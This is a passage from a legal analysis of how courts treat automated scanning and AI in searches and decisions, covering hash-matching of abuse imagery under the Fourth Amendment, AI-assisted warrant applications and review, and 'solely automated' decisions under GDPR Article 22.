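Newsom thinks the scope of a private search depends mainly on which items the private party examined, and much less on how closely. The employees in *Jacobsen* gave no detailed account of the powder, and the Supreme Court did not require one. If a police search could be no more detailed than a company's report, police powers would depend on how well the company investigates. Newsom contrasts this with *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a Tenth Circuit decision written by Neil Gorsuch before he joined the Supreme Court. AOL's software had found a match for one attachment to an email, but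 NCMEC also opened the email and three other attachments. This went beyond the private search because AOL had not examined those items.

This distinction works well for *Ackerman* but less well for *Walter*, where the recipients already had the films and had even held one to the light. The FBI's mistake was to look further into the same items. Newsom can reply that the recipients never examined the films' contents. But then a court has to decide what counts as examining contents, which was the original dispute about the hash.

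### Whose privacy was it?

Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so a defendant can't challenge a search of somebody else's property. Thacker argues that if Lowers could not object to a search of a stranger's file, then Google's look at that file could not reduce Lowers's privacy in his own copy.

Newsom replies that the question is whether the defendant has any privacy interest left for the Fourth Amendment to protect. The match guarantees that the file an employee flagged is also in the defendant's account, so the employee's earlier judgment applies to the defendant's copy too.

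Thacker's reversal isn't logically necessary. A fact about one copy of a document can tell people a great deal about another copy, whoever owns each. But *Jacobsen* involved the owner's own package, which somebody had already opened. Extending it to cases where somebody has opened only an identical package is a real step, though the Eleventh Circuit had taken a similar one in its 2009 decision about the pallet.

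Thacker also argues, without relying on ownership, that even a perfect hash repeats the first reviewer's mistakes. Companies must report "apparent" abuse material, so doubtful images can end up on their lists. Once a misjudged image's hash is on a list, the software repeats the mistake for everyone who has a copy. In *United States v. Holmes* (2024), Facebook reported a hash match for two images that did not meet the federal definition, and the Ninth Circuit found that an FBI agent had violated the Fourth Amendment by opening them without a warrant.

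Lowers still lost because the Fourth Circuit found the link between the unlawful look and the later discoveries too weak to exclude the evidence. Seven months had passed, and Lowers had agreed to two interviews, let officers search his phone and laptop, and confessed. Judge King agreed with that result but would have accepted the hash match as a private search. The authorities had held the files for over seven months before the detective opened any, which suggests that a warrant requirement would hardly have hindered the investigation.

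### The evidence on reliability

In Lowers's case, the government told the trial court that no hearing was necessary. The judge then relied on other courts' findings to call Google's system "exceedingly reliable". When the appeals judges asked how accurate it was, the government's lawyer offered odds of more than one in 9.2 quintillion and conceded that no expert in the record had said so. The record did contain a Google employee's statement that the system could identify "exact or very similar" images. The Fourth Circuit held that the government had to prove the technology's reliability, whereas the Sixth Circuit had left the defendant to disprove it.

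In Brillhart's case the government did call witnesses. A police investigator testified that two files with the same hash are the same file, and a Google records custodian described the hash as a digital fingerprint. Nobody offered contrary evidence. Newsom notes this difference between the two records, but the difference does not explain the split, because the Fourth Circuit also held that a person keeps their privacy in a file unless someone has visually inspected it before the police do. Under that rule, better evidence about the software would not have changed the result.

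The odds that courts cite for hash matching vary widely. Newsom collects figures of less than one in a billion, one in fifty billion and one in 9,223,372,036,854,775,808 (2 to the 63rd power), along with a finding that files with the same hash are 99.99 per cent likely to be identical. These figures don't all measure the same thing. The number of comparisons also matters. If a company compares a billion files with a list of a million hashes, it makes 10^15 comparisons. If two different files shared a hash once in every billion comparisons, the scan would produce about a million false matches. At one in 9.2 quintillion, the chance of any false match in the scan would be about one in nine thousand.

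The number of possible MD5 strings suggests that accidental matches are even rarer, so "virtual certainty" is a fair description of an exact match. We can't infer from this how accurate a program that looks for similar images is. Its error rate depends on how much similarity it accepts, and has to be measured.

### The Gasper petition

In a Wisconsin case, Snapchat's software identified a 16-second video in Michael Gasper's account as known abuse material, and nobody at Snapchat watched it. Nobody at NCMEC watched it either, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). NCMEC relied on a match to "visually similar files" that its staff had previously viewed and categorised. The state justice department and then a local officer viewed the video before the police sought a warrant.

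The trial court granted Gasper's motion to exclude the evidence, but the state Supreme Court disagreed in January 2026. According to the State Bar of Wisconsin's summary, it held that the private-search doctrine applied and the Fourth Amendment was not implicated. Justice Rebecca Dallet agreed that the evidence should not be excluded but disagreed with this reasoning. Courthouse News reports that she accepted Gasper's argument that Snapchat had not learned from the match what happened in the video, so the investigator had gone further than Snapchat.

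Gasper asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. Wisconsin at first declined to respond, and the Court then requested a response (U.S. Supreme Court, *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin*, 2026). In its *Brief in Opposition* (Kaul, Conway and Blimling, 2026), the state argued that the Wisconsin ruling was interlocutory, meaning that it came while the prosecution was still going on. The state also argued that the disputed look would not affect the prosecution even if Gasper won, as Mealey's reported in *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute* (2026).

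The justices were due to consider the petition at their private conference on 28 September 2026. In its *Order List* (2026) of 5 October, the U.S. Supreme Court did not grant review, send the case back to Wisconsin or ask for the federal government's views. The lower courts' disagreement therefore remained.

That disagreement would matter much less if users give up their Fourth Amendment rights in stored files by agreeing to a provider's terms of service, because the police could then open the files whether or not a human or a computer had looked at them first. Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, say that the Seventh Circuit held in May 2026 that a user named Adam Blocker had given up his rights this way. They argue that this conflicts with *Chatrie*, where the Supreme Court refused to treat ordinary phone use as sharing private information with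 the government. The Eleventh Circuit called Brillhart's expectation of privacy a close question and did not decide it. The Fourth Circuit compared Google Drive to a hotel room, where guests expect housekeeping to come in but don't expect the police.

### When no person has seen the file

The Eleventh Circuit was able to accept Google's software because a person had classified the original image. In footnote 4, Judge Newsom leaves open whether the Fourth Amendment requires any human involvement in a private search.

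Newer software raises that question directly. A classifier is a program trained on examples to estimate whether a new file belongs to a category. Some LLMs can examine an image and describe it in words. Neither needs a list of known files, so both can flag a new photograph or a newly generated image before anyone has added it to a list.

Generated images can make it harder for a program to identify contraband. *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), a Seventh Circuit opinion, describes a man charged with using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children. Lee notes that such images can be virtually indistinguishable from pictures of real abuse. The trial court had dismissed the charge of possessing them, citing a First Amendment right to possess obscene material at home, and the government appealed. The law treats images of real children differently,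 so whether an image is contraband may depend on how someone made it, which a program often can't determine from the picture alone.

A model that describes a new image would meet two of the Fourth Circuit's objections to hash matching. It analyzes the suspect's own file, so nobody has to infer the contents from someone else's copy, and it can describe what the picture shows, which a 32-character hash can't. But the court also required that someone visually inspect the file, and its remark that nobody at Google had "laid eyes on" the contents suggests that it meant a person.

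The Eleventh Circuit's reasoning has the opposite difficulty. Newsom described hash matching as a way to save one person from confirming what another had already concluded, but no one has yet reached a conclusion about a new image. Still, Newsom applied a test of virtual certainty, which does not by its terms require a human, so a court could accept a model's look if the model were reliable enough.

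*Walter* can support either side. The model's description might be only a very detailed label on a film no one has watched. Or the model might be like a recipient who watched the film and told the FBI what was in it, in which case the agents could have watched it too. A court that prefers the second comparison still has to decide how far to trust the model.

### How often would a flag be right?

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a classifier over one billion files, of which 10,000 are illegal. The classifier detects 99 per cent of the illegal files and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the lawful ones. It therefore flags 9,900 illegal files and about one million lawful ones, so only about 1 per cent of the files it flags are illegal.

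As with the official's list of likely attackers, most of the flags are wrong, because lawful files outnumber illegal ones by about 100,000 to one. Even if the classifier were 99.9 per cent accurate on lawful files, an officer who opened everything it flagged would see about a hundred lawful files for each illegal one. Many of the lawful files would probably be the kind that people most want to keep private, such as parents' photographs of their children in the bath or pictures taken for a doctor. Nobody could be virtually certain of what a flagged file contained, and the flag alone would hardly give the police probable cause for a warrant.

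For 99 per cent of its flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one lawful file in ten million, and for 99.99 per cent, only about one in a billion. A second classifier with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Counting only files that both flag would leave 9,801 illegal files and about 1,000 lawful ones, so 91 per cent of the flags would be right. But two models trained on similar pictures will probably misclassify many of the same ones, so the real figure could be much lower.

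Flags from the same classifier are far more reliable when illegal files are common. Suppose it examines an account containing 500 illegal files and 500 lawful ones. On average, it would flag 495 illegal files and 0.5 lawful files, so 99.9 per cent of its flags would be right. A court therefore can't rely on a general accuracy figure and needs to know how many files the software scanned, how common illegal files were among them, and how many of the flags were correct.

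The company could instead have a person look at every flagged file before reporting it. At ten seconds each, a million files would take about 2,800 hours, or less than a year and a half of one person's working time. Wisconsin Law Journal's *Fourth Amendment-Private Search Doctrine* (2026) describes a case in which Google's systems flagged suspected images in Andreas Rauch Sharak's account and an employee viewed them before Google sent its report. When an employee has already viewed the files, it is much easier to defend the police viewing them later under *Jacobsen*. But the company's staff would also see a million lawful private files, which is itself an intrusion, although the Fourth Amendment doesn't regulate it.

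### If a machine's look counts

Treating a model's look as equivalent to a human's protects people when the government runs a model over everyone's messages, because the scan is then a search. But it weakens their protection when a company runs the model and passes on the results, because the police can then claim to be repeating what the company already did.

In the second case, suppose an email provider offers an LLM that summarises each incoming message for its users. If a machine's look counts, and scope depends on which items the private party examined, the provider has arguably searched the entire mailbox. Police who received the messages from the provider could argue that reading them only repeated the same look more thoroughly. The requirement of virtual certainty should defeat that argument, since a summary leaves out most of what a message says. But the Eleventh Circuit's emphasis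 on breadth weakens that safeguard, and the court would need to say more about depth before applying its reasoning to software that reads everything.

A court could answer both questions the same way, but either answer would remove some protection. If it counts machines as observers, government scans become searches, but the police may open a file without a warrant after a reliable company scan. If it doesn't, as under Kerr's human-observation test, the government may scan freely so long as no person learns the contents, but the police need a warrant to open a file that only a company's software has examined.

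To protect people in both situations, a court could hold that a machine's look is enough to be a search by the government but not enough to be a private search that police may repeat without a warrant. *Walter* already treats human looks this way. FBI agents who opened the packages themselves and held a film to the light would have been searching, even if they could not make out the picture. But when private people did the same thing, it did not entitle the agents to watch the film without a warrant. A look can intrude on someone's privacy without revealing enough to make the next look harmless. The government must also prove that an exception to the warrant requirement applies, so doubts about the software can reasonably count against the government.

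The combination that favours the police in both situations is harder to defend. It treats a government model as revealing nothing when it reads a message, but a company's model as revealing enough that an officer can open the message without a warrant. Someone could try to reconcile the two by counting only what people learn, since nobody learns anything from a government scan that produces no output, while the police do learn something from a company's report. On that view, though, an officer without a warrant may learn only what was already in the report, and opening a photograph almost always reveals more than a flag or a description.

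## Must a human judge weigh the warrant?

When police do need a warrant, an officer sets out the facts in an affidavit, a written statement made under oath, and a magistrate decides whether those facts amount to probable cause. A magistrate is any official with the power to issue warrants, usually a judge. Some police officers now draft reports with LLMs, and some courts are testing them as legal assistants, so an AI could help prepare a warrant application or help review it.

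### What the Supreme Court asks of a magistrate

In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), officers in Seattle smelled burning opium outside a hotel room, went in without a warrant and arrested the woman inside. The Court accepted that the smell might have persuaded a magistrate to issue a warrant, but it reversed her conviction because the officers had judged the evidence themselves. Justice Jackson wrote that a "neutral and detached magistrate" must draw the inferences from the evidence, because the officer is engaged in the "often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime".

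The magistrate who issues a warrant need not be a lawyer. Tampa, Florida, let municipal court clerks issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances, and a man arrested for impaired driving challenged the practice. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it, holding that whoever issues a warrant must be neutral and detached and able to determine whether probable cause exists. The clerks worked under a judge's supervision, had no ties to the police and dealt with simple offences. The Court did not decide whether a state could give this power to someone outside the judicial branch.

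A properly appointed magistrate can still fail to act as one. In *Lo-Ji Sales v. New York* (1979), a town justice signed an open-ended warrant for an adult bookshop, then went there with the police and spent nearly six hours choosing what to seize. The Court held that he had joined the search party. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), which created the good-faith exception, the Court also said that a magistrate must not serve merely as a rubber stamp for the police.

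The Fourth Amendment also requires an "Oath or affirmation" in support of the warrant. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can have a warrant voided by proving both that the officer lied or recklessly disregarded the truth in the affidavit and that the rest of the affidavit does not show probable cause. An honest or careless mistake is not enough.

### Could software qualify?

Software is in some ways more neutral than a judge. Judges see the same officers again and again, and *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), a study of search warrants in Utah, suggests that a judge may think about how a refusal will affect that relationship. A program has no such relationship to protect, but the company that sells it might. In *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), the Supreme Court disqualified a justice of the peace who earned five dollars for each warrant he issued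 and nothing for each one he refused. A vendor that needs to keep the police happy would have a similar interest in approving warrants. If the same vendor also sold the police their drafting software, it would be reviewing applications that its own product had helped write.

Capability is hard to test because probable cause is a vague standard. The Court has called it a "fluid concept" that does not reduce to a neat set of rules. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1982 survey that asked 166 judges how certain a magistrate must be. The answers ranged from 10 to 90 per cent and averaged about 45. A checklist program could not apply such a vague standard, but an LLM can weigh unusual facts described in ordinary words. For the simple offences in *Shadwick*, a current model could probably meet the Court's test of capability.

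The oath requirement does not prevent software from acting as a magistrate, because the magistrate does not swear to the facts. The witness does, and nobody can prosecute a program for perjury, so a person has to vouch for every fact in the affidavit.

In *Johnson*, Justice Jackson was contrasting magistrates with police officers and had no reason to consider machines. But if a human magistrate signs the warrant, *Johnson* requires that magistrate to have drawn the inferences from the evidence, and the signature does not show who drew them.

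### Three minutes in Utah

The best evidence of how magistrates handle warrant applications comes from Utah, where officers apply through an electronic system called e-Warrants. De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained the system's timestamps through a public-records request and matched them to the texts of approved applications. The data cover 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020, submitted by more than 3,200 officers to nearly 120 judges and magistrates.

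The system measures the time from when the judge opens the application to when the judge approves or refuses it. This time includes any interruptions and any editing of the warrant, so the researchers treat it as the most the judge could have spent reading.

The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and about one in ten took a minute or less. Judges approved 93 per cent of applications on first submission and 98 per cent eventually, not counting those that officers withdrew. The median refusal took almost seven minutes.

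An average adult would need just over four minutes to read the median approved affidavit, which had 979 words. The median approval took two minutes and fifty seconds. Judges may read legal forms faster than most people, and they can safely skip the standard wording. Still, one judge approved a night-time, no-knock search in 46 seconds on an affidavit of nearly 2,700 words. Another took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for "a rose gold iPhone" that did not name the owner, so on its face it covered any rose gold iPhone.

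The researchers also found almost no correlation between an affidavit's length and its review time, which de Figueiredo took as a sign of perfunctory reading in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*. That inference is weaker than it looks, because files that judges left open for hours, in one case for 43 hours, can hide a relationship between length and time in an ordinary correlation. Judges apparently did spend more time on longer kinds of affidavit, according to the medians by type of crime in the appendix by de Figueiredo and colleagues. Motor-vehicle affidavits had a median of 663 words and took about two minutes, while vice affidavits had a median of 1,392 words and took almost four. In all five main categories, the medians imply a pace of roughly 330 to 365 words a minute, which left little time for thinking.

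Utah's judiciary disputes the study. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it said that it had pointed out inaccurate data and problems with the method almost a year before publication, and that the researchers chose not to make its suggested corrections. The statement did not specify the inaccuracies. The judiciary also said the average review took about twelve minutes.

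An average of twelve minutes and a median of three can both be right, because a few very long reviews raise an average but barely change a median. The researchers' average is about nine minutes without the seventeen reviews longer than sixty hours, and almost twenty-three minutes with them. It would matter more if the software had timed reviews incorrectly. Some judges reported that it had ejected them during a review, which could have restarted the clock and made reviews look shorter. The researchers found no sign of this but concede that their data might not show it.

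Nobody knows how long a review ought to take or how many applications deserve refusal. Officers learn what judges want, so a high approval rate may partly reflect good applications. Quick reviews are not new. A 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings found a median review time of two minutes and twelve seconds. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Maximo Langer accepts that there is no baseline but finds the researchers' concerns persuasive. The differences between judges support his view. Some approved nearly every application while others refused more than a fifth, and approval rates within the same district could differ by fifteen or twenty percentage points. Differences in the applications are unlikely to explain all of this variation.

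### An affidavit that an LLM drafted

On 29 October 2026 an Arizona state trooper arrested Anthony Quidera for driving under the influence. The trooper reported a speed of 100 miles an hour, a smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and six of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). Those facts would ordinarily be more than enough for probable cause. But the report ended with a note that the trooper had prepared it with help from a product called Truleo AI, and that "all facts and statements are based solely on the officer's account" (Henderson, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, 2026).

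At Quidera's first court appearance, the court commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, said he could not meaningfully weigh whether a generative AI had written some or all of the allegations. He therefore could not find probable cause and released Quidera, but left the prosecution free to continue. Quidera then missed his next court date. Fenzel was reviewing an arrest, not a warrant application, but both reviews look for probable cause in the same kind of statement.

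The ruling's weak point is that officers have never had to write their own affidavits. Prosecutors sometimes help, and Utah's system fills in standard wording from a template before the officer types anything. The officer swears that the facts are true, regardless of who chose the wording.

Unlike a template, an LLM can supply facts. A model that has processed thousands of drink-driving reports may add bloodshot eyes because such reports usually mention them, and a tired officer may not notice. It can also supply inferences. If the officer dictates that a man put something in his pocket and the draft says he was "concealing" it, the officer ends up swearing, as an observation, to an inference that was the magistrate's to make.

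*Franks* gives little protection against this. An officer who signs a draft without reading it might count as reckless, but one who reads it quickly and misses an invented detail has probably only been careless, which is not enough to invalidate the warrant.

The Arizona Department of Public Safety has a policy meant to prevent such errors. Its lawyer told ABC News that the trooper remains the author and must check the draft against body-camera footage and other evidence, and that a supervisor must then review the report. A trooper who has checked the draft this way can honestly swear to the report. But the commissioner could not tell from the note whether this trooper had done so.

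Fenzel knew about the AI only because the trooper disclosed it, so rulings like his give officers a reason not to disclose it. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that later in November the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, the local prosecutor, warned police agencies about AI disclosures in their written narratives. Courts could reduce the incentive to hide AI use by asking every applicant whether software helped with the affidavit, and by making the police keep the officer's original notes or dictation along with the first draft. The federal rules allow a magistrate who still has doubts to question the officer under oath, and a few questions to the trooper might have settled Fenzel's doubt.

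### A summary prepared for the judge

Suppose the officer writes the affidavit and an LLM summarises it for the magistrate. A magistrate who reads only the summary is relying on a document that nobody has sworn to. If the affidavit calls an informant "reliable on one occasion" and the summary shortens this to "reliable", the officer has told the truth, so the defendant has nobody to accuse under *Franks*. The magistrate still reaches the final conclusion, but the model has already selected the facts to treat as important, and that selection is a large part of the inference.

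Courts have begun to use LLMs for related tasks. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing a tool from the company Learned Hand that drafts orders and research memos. Judges use it mainly in civil cases, though documents CalMatters obtained point to possible uses in criminal cases. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reported in March that the Los Angeles court was not using it in any criminal proceedings, and that the contract would allow limited use on applications for relief after conviction. State rules require judges to consider disclosing their use of generative AI, but not to disclose it. A federal judge writing in Judicature, a journal about the courts, describes using such tools to find exhibits and summarise testimony when drafting findings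 of fact.

In those settings, lawyers for both sides know the record and can object when a ruling misstates it. But the person whose house the police want to search does not know about the warrant application, so nobody in the process is in a position to notice what a summary left out.

The gain would also be small in most cases. A magistrate can read a typical Utah affidavit in full in about four minutes, so a summary might save three. The gain could be larger for long affidavits. One of the affidavits that a judge approved within a minute ran to 10,664 words, or about 45 minutes of ordinary reading, though the judge may have seen a nearly identical one before. For a document that long, software could mark the passages that bear on each element of probable cause and leave the magistrate to read them in the officer's own words. The magistrate would still depend on the software to mark the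 right passages, but would at least be weighing sworn evidence.

The National Center for State Courts, which advises American courts, has addressed AI evidence that officers submit with warrant applications, rather than AI that reviews the applications. Its *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications* introduces a bench card, a short guide for use in court, on judging the reliability of what officers submit. The card calls for heightened scrutiny of material from AI tools such as facial recognition. A magistrate who used an LLM to summarise a face-recognition match would need to apply that scrutiny to both the LLM and the face-recognition program.

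### A system that recommends approval

A model's recommendation leaves the oath intact, because the officer still swears to the affidavit and the magistrate can read it. But the model has already drawn the inference that *Johnson* assigns to the magistrate, who can either draw it again independently or adopt the model's.

Utah's records show why the obvious way to build such a system, training it on past decisions, would fail. A program that approved everything would agree with the judges on about 93 per cent of first submissions, so a high rate of agreement would prove almost nothing. Utah also keeps the text of approved affidavits but not, as far as de Figueiredo and colleagues could establish, the text of refused ones, so a model trained on that archive would never see an application that a judge turned down.

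Training a model on the results of searches would be better. After a search, officers file a return listing what they found, and the model could learn which kinds of affidavit lead to evidence. Judges apparently get no such feedback now, so the same data would help them even without a recommendation from the model. But a successful search does not prove that the officer had probable cause beforehand, and there are no returns for searches that judges refused to allow.

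De Figueiredo and colleagues reject a simpler version of the idea, a warrant equivalent of the bail schedule, in which fixed factors determine the outcome. They expect it would be clumsy and might widen race and class disparities. An LLM would be less clumsy because it need not rely on a fixed list. It could still widen disparities, because a model can learn patterns from past policing even if no one lists race as a factor.

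### Would software read more than a hurried judge?

The argument for an AI check starts from the three-minute review time. An LLM would process all 2,700 words of the no-knock affidavit at any hour. It would very likely have flagged that the iPhone warrant named nobody. The researchers also found a warrant for DNA swabs where the affidavit reported only a stolen gun under a car seat and gave no reason for wanting DNA. A model could flag that gap in seconds. If a tired judge is the only safeguard, adding a model that processes every affidavit in full looks like a clear improvement.

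Even if the judge came to rely on the software and stopped reading, as the usual reply predicts, that would not by itself make the software a bad idea. Suppose that 100 applications are defective, and that a hurried judge working alone would notice 40 of them and the software would notice 80. If the judge reads as before, and the two miss things independently, 12 defective applications get through. If the judge shows complete automation bias, meaning that the judge always accepts the software's output, 20 get through. That is worse than 12 but much better than the 60 that the judge would miss alone.

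One answer is that nobody has measured how many defective warrants software would catch, and that officers would change the rate by adapting to the software. Utah already lets officers resubmit applications, and about seven in ten of those that were initially refused or withdrawn later succeeded. One warrant was submitted seventeen times. Some officers told the researchers that they had held applications back until a more favourable judge came on duty. A single checker for every application would end that kind of judge-shopping, but officers with access to a similar model could revise a draft until it passed, so the affidavit would contain whatever the checker looks for. Neither software nor a magistrate who has only the paper can tell that an officer is lying. Later investigations found that officers had perjured themselves to get the warrants for the raids in which police killed Breonna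 Taylor in Louisville and Amir Locke in Minneapolis.

The deeper argument for a human judge does not depend on error rates. In *Johnson*, the Court assumed that the officers might have been right and still held that they could not decide for themselves whether to search. On this view, the warrant rule exists so that an accountable official, separate from the police, has understood and accepted the reasons for a search. De Figueiredo and colleagues quote the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who wrote in 2017 that judgment is necessary because "it keeps the exercise of power intelligible". A judge who follows the software without reading the application cannot explain the search, even if the software was right. But a judge who approves 2,700 words in 46 seconds cannot explain it either, so the argument counts against relying on AI only to the extent that it already counts against much of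 current practice.

Both sides can accept software that looks only for defects, provided the judge reads the warrant application first. The judge would record a provisional decision, and the software would then list missing names, unsupported requests and contradictions. A report that found no defects would still reassure the judge, but only after the judge had formed a view. Courts would have to enforce this sequence, because a judge who could see the list first would be tempted to start there.

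Later challenges are not a reliable check on whether a magistrate weighed the warrant. Under *Leon*, the good-faith exception does not apply when a magistrate has wholly abandoned the judicial role, but an officer who receives a signed warrant usually can't know how the magistrate reached the decision. Successful challenges are also rare. A study of about 7,500 cases in three states found that motions to suppress physical evidence succeeded in 0.69 per cent of the cases. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that defence lawyers could cite short review times when they attack a warrant. If a court adopted AI review, lawyers would also need to know whether the magistrate had opened the affidavit before the software's report. A system like Utah's could record that with one more timestamp.

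## When a decision is "based solely on automated processing" under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the lawfulness of a refused loan or benefit in the European Union can depend on whether an organisation's staff really took part in the decision or only formally approved it. In Utah, by contrast, a judge's approval of a search counts even if it took 46 seconds, and a defendant will rarely get a court to examine what the judge did in that time.

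### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 covers a decision only if it rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their health, reliability or performance at work. IAPP's *Automated decision-making or automated decision-execution?* describes regulators' guidelines that treat cancelling a contract as a legal effect. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. A streaming service's film suggestions are fully automated but have no such effect.

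An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, which under recital 71 should include human intervention "in any case". The rule is stricter for sensitive information such as health data, which an organisation may use for a solely automated decision only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

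In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, decided that Article 22 bans these decisions, with exceptions. Lawyers had disagreed about whether it was a ban or only let people object to them. As the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the automated decisions?*, an organisation that makes such a decision without an exception breaks the law even if no applicant complains.

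### The gap left by "solely"

France's data protection law of 1978 barred courts from relying on an automated profile, even in part, for any ruling that assessed someone's conduct. Administrative and private decisions could use such a profile as long as it was not the only basis. The European directive of 1995 applied the weaker restriction, on decisions based "solely" on automated processing, to every kind of decision, and the GDPR kept it.

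If "based solely on automated processing" is read literally, organisations can easily avoid it. A bank could have a clerk click "confirm" on each refusal its software produces, or buy the assessment from another company, which would then say that it only supplies information. The researchers Reuben Binns and Michael Veale call this the difficulty of "locating decisions". When several steps lead to an outcome, someone has to say at which step the organisation decided.

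Governments have also used the literal reading. *When is a decision automated?* describes officials defending a UK visa algorithm by saying that it did not make the final decision. The Dutch system for assessing childcare benefits did not make the final decision either, but it still led to serious harm. Authorities relied on its risk assessments when they accused thousands of families of fraud and took more than a thousand children into care. The families fell into debt, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

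The think tank Future of Privacy Forum points out in a survey of European cases, FPF (2022), that the GDPR's general principles, including fairness and transparency, apply to automated decisions whether or not Article 22 does. But those principles do not give anyone a right to human intervention. The survey also found that processing can sometimes count as "solely automated" despite some human involvement. Two lines of cases have since made that much clearer. Courts have treated an early automated step as the decision, and they have disregarded a human step that made no real difference.

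### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is Germany's main credit information agency. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a note on the case, explains how such agencies work. When a lender asks about an applicant, the agency runs an algorithm on that person's data and returns a score estimating how likely they are to pay. The lender considers the score along with other factors, but usually refuses the application if the score is low.

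A lender refused a loan to a person known in the proceedings as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details, such as the weight it gave each factor, as a trade secret. It also said the lenders made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse. When the authority took no action against SCHUFA, OQ sued the authority in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

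In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the *SCHUFA* judgment, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision based solely on automated processing if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to cover acts that affect a person in many different ways, including the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. To assess the effect on the applicant, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that lenders refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

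The Court was mainly worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA's scoring would be merely preparatory and Article 22 would not apply to it. The applicant could not then require SCHUFA to explain the logic of an automated decision, and the lender generally could not explain it either because it did not have the information.

The Court did not ban credit scoring, and it left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law validly authorised it. It also did not specify how much a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. A lender that follows the score in almost all cases clearly qualifies, but the Court gave no guidance on one that follows it in 70 per cent of cases, or that follows low scores and ignores high ones.

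The test also makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on what its customers do. Suppose one bank refuses everyone with a score below a certain figure, while at another a loan officer calls applicants, checks their payslips and sometimes lends to people with poor scores. The same score is a decision when it goes to the first bank but may not be one when it goes to the second. SCHUFA can ask its customers how they use its scores, but it can't watch them. Companies were understandably concerned. *Decoding Responsibility in the Era of Automated Decisions* (2024), from CIPL, a policy centre at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, draws on roundtables and workshops about the judgment's practical consequences.

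Bristows reads the judgment as extending, in principle, to any service provider whose customers draw strongly on its automated output when making contractual decisions. A company that sells an LLM for ranking job applicants fits that description quite well, even if it states in its terms of service that the employer always makes the final choice.

An Austrian case tested the same reasoning within a single public agency. The Austrian employment service developed an algorithm, AMAS, that grouped jobseekers by their chances of finding work, so that counsellors could decide what support to offer. The data protection authority prohibited its use in 2020. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the employment service because the counsellors had the final say. In December 2023, shortly after *SCHUFA*, the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling, holding that the question is how far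 the counsellors' decisions actually depend on the algorithm's result, even if they formally have the final say (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025).

I think the Austrian ruling is the more useful precedent for government offices.

It concerns officials and software in the same organisation, so nobody is missing information held by another company. The remaining danger is that the office uses a nominal human decision to avoid the rule.

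### Uber and Ola: checks that were only symbolic

The Amsterdam courts examined the human role in such decisions when several drivers, most from the United Kingdom, sued Uber for permanently closing their accounts over alleged fraud. The case was heard there because Uber runs its European business from the Netherlands. The drivers said that software had dismissed them. Uber answered that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that members of a specialist risk team had investigated and made the decisions.

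The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account in March 2021, but the Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023. It held that the human involvement had been little more than a symbolic act, so the dismissals were solely automated decisions. Uber had not shown what its employees actually did in these cases or what qualified them to judge the evidence, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts.

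The two rulings differ mainly in the proof the judges demanded. The District Court accepted a description of Uber's general procedure, while the Court of Appeal wanted to know what had happened to these particular drivers. The Court of Appeal's approach suits the facts, because a driver cannot find out what an employee in another country looked at, whereas Uber can keep a record. An organisation that keeps no record of its reviews therefore risks losing even if its staff did the work properly.

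Drivers also sued Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. The District Court found that Ola's deductions from drivers' pay were automated decisions, because its system made them without any human involvement, so the court did not have to consider whether a human check was merely symbolic.

For this kind of work, EU law now goes further than Article 22. Under a directive on platform work that member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, a human must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing is then no longer in dispute, but a court may still have to decide whether an employee who clicked "close account" took the decision. Regulators have drawn up criteria for real human involvement, and the UK has written its own into Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR.

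### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the organisation must explain

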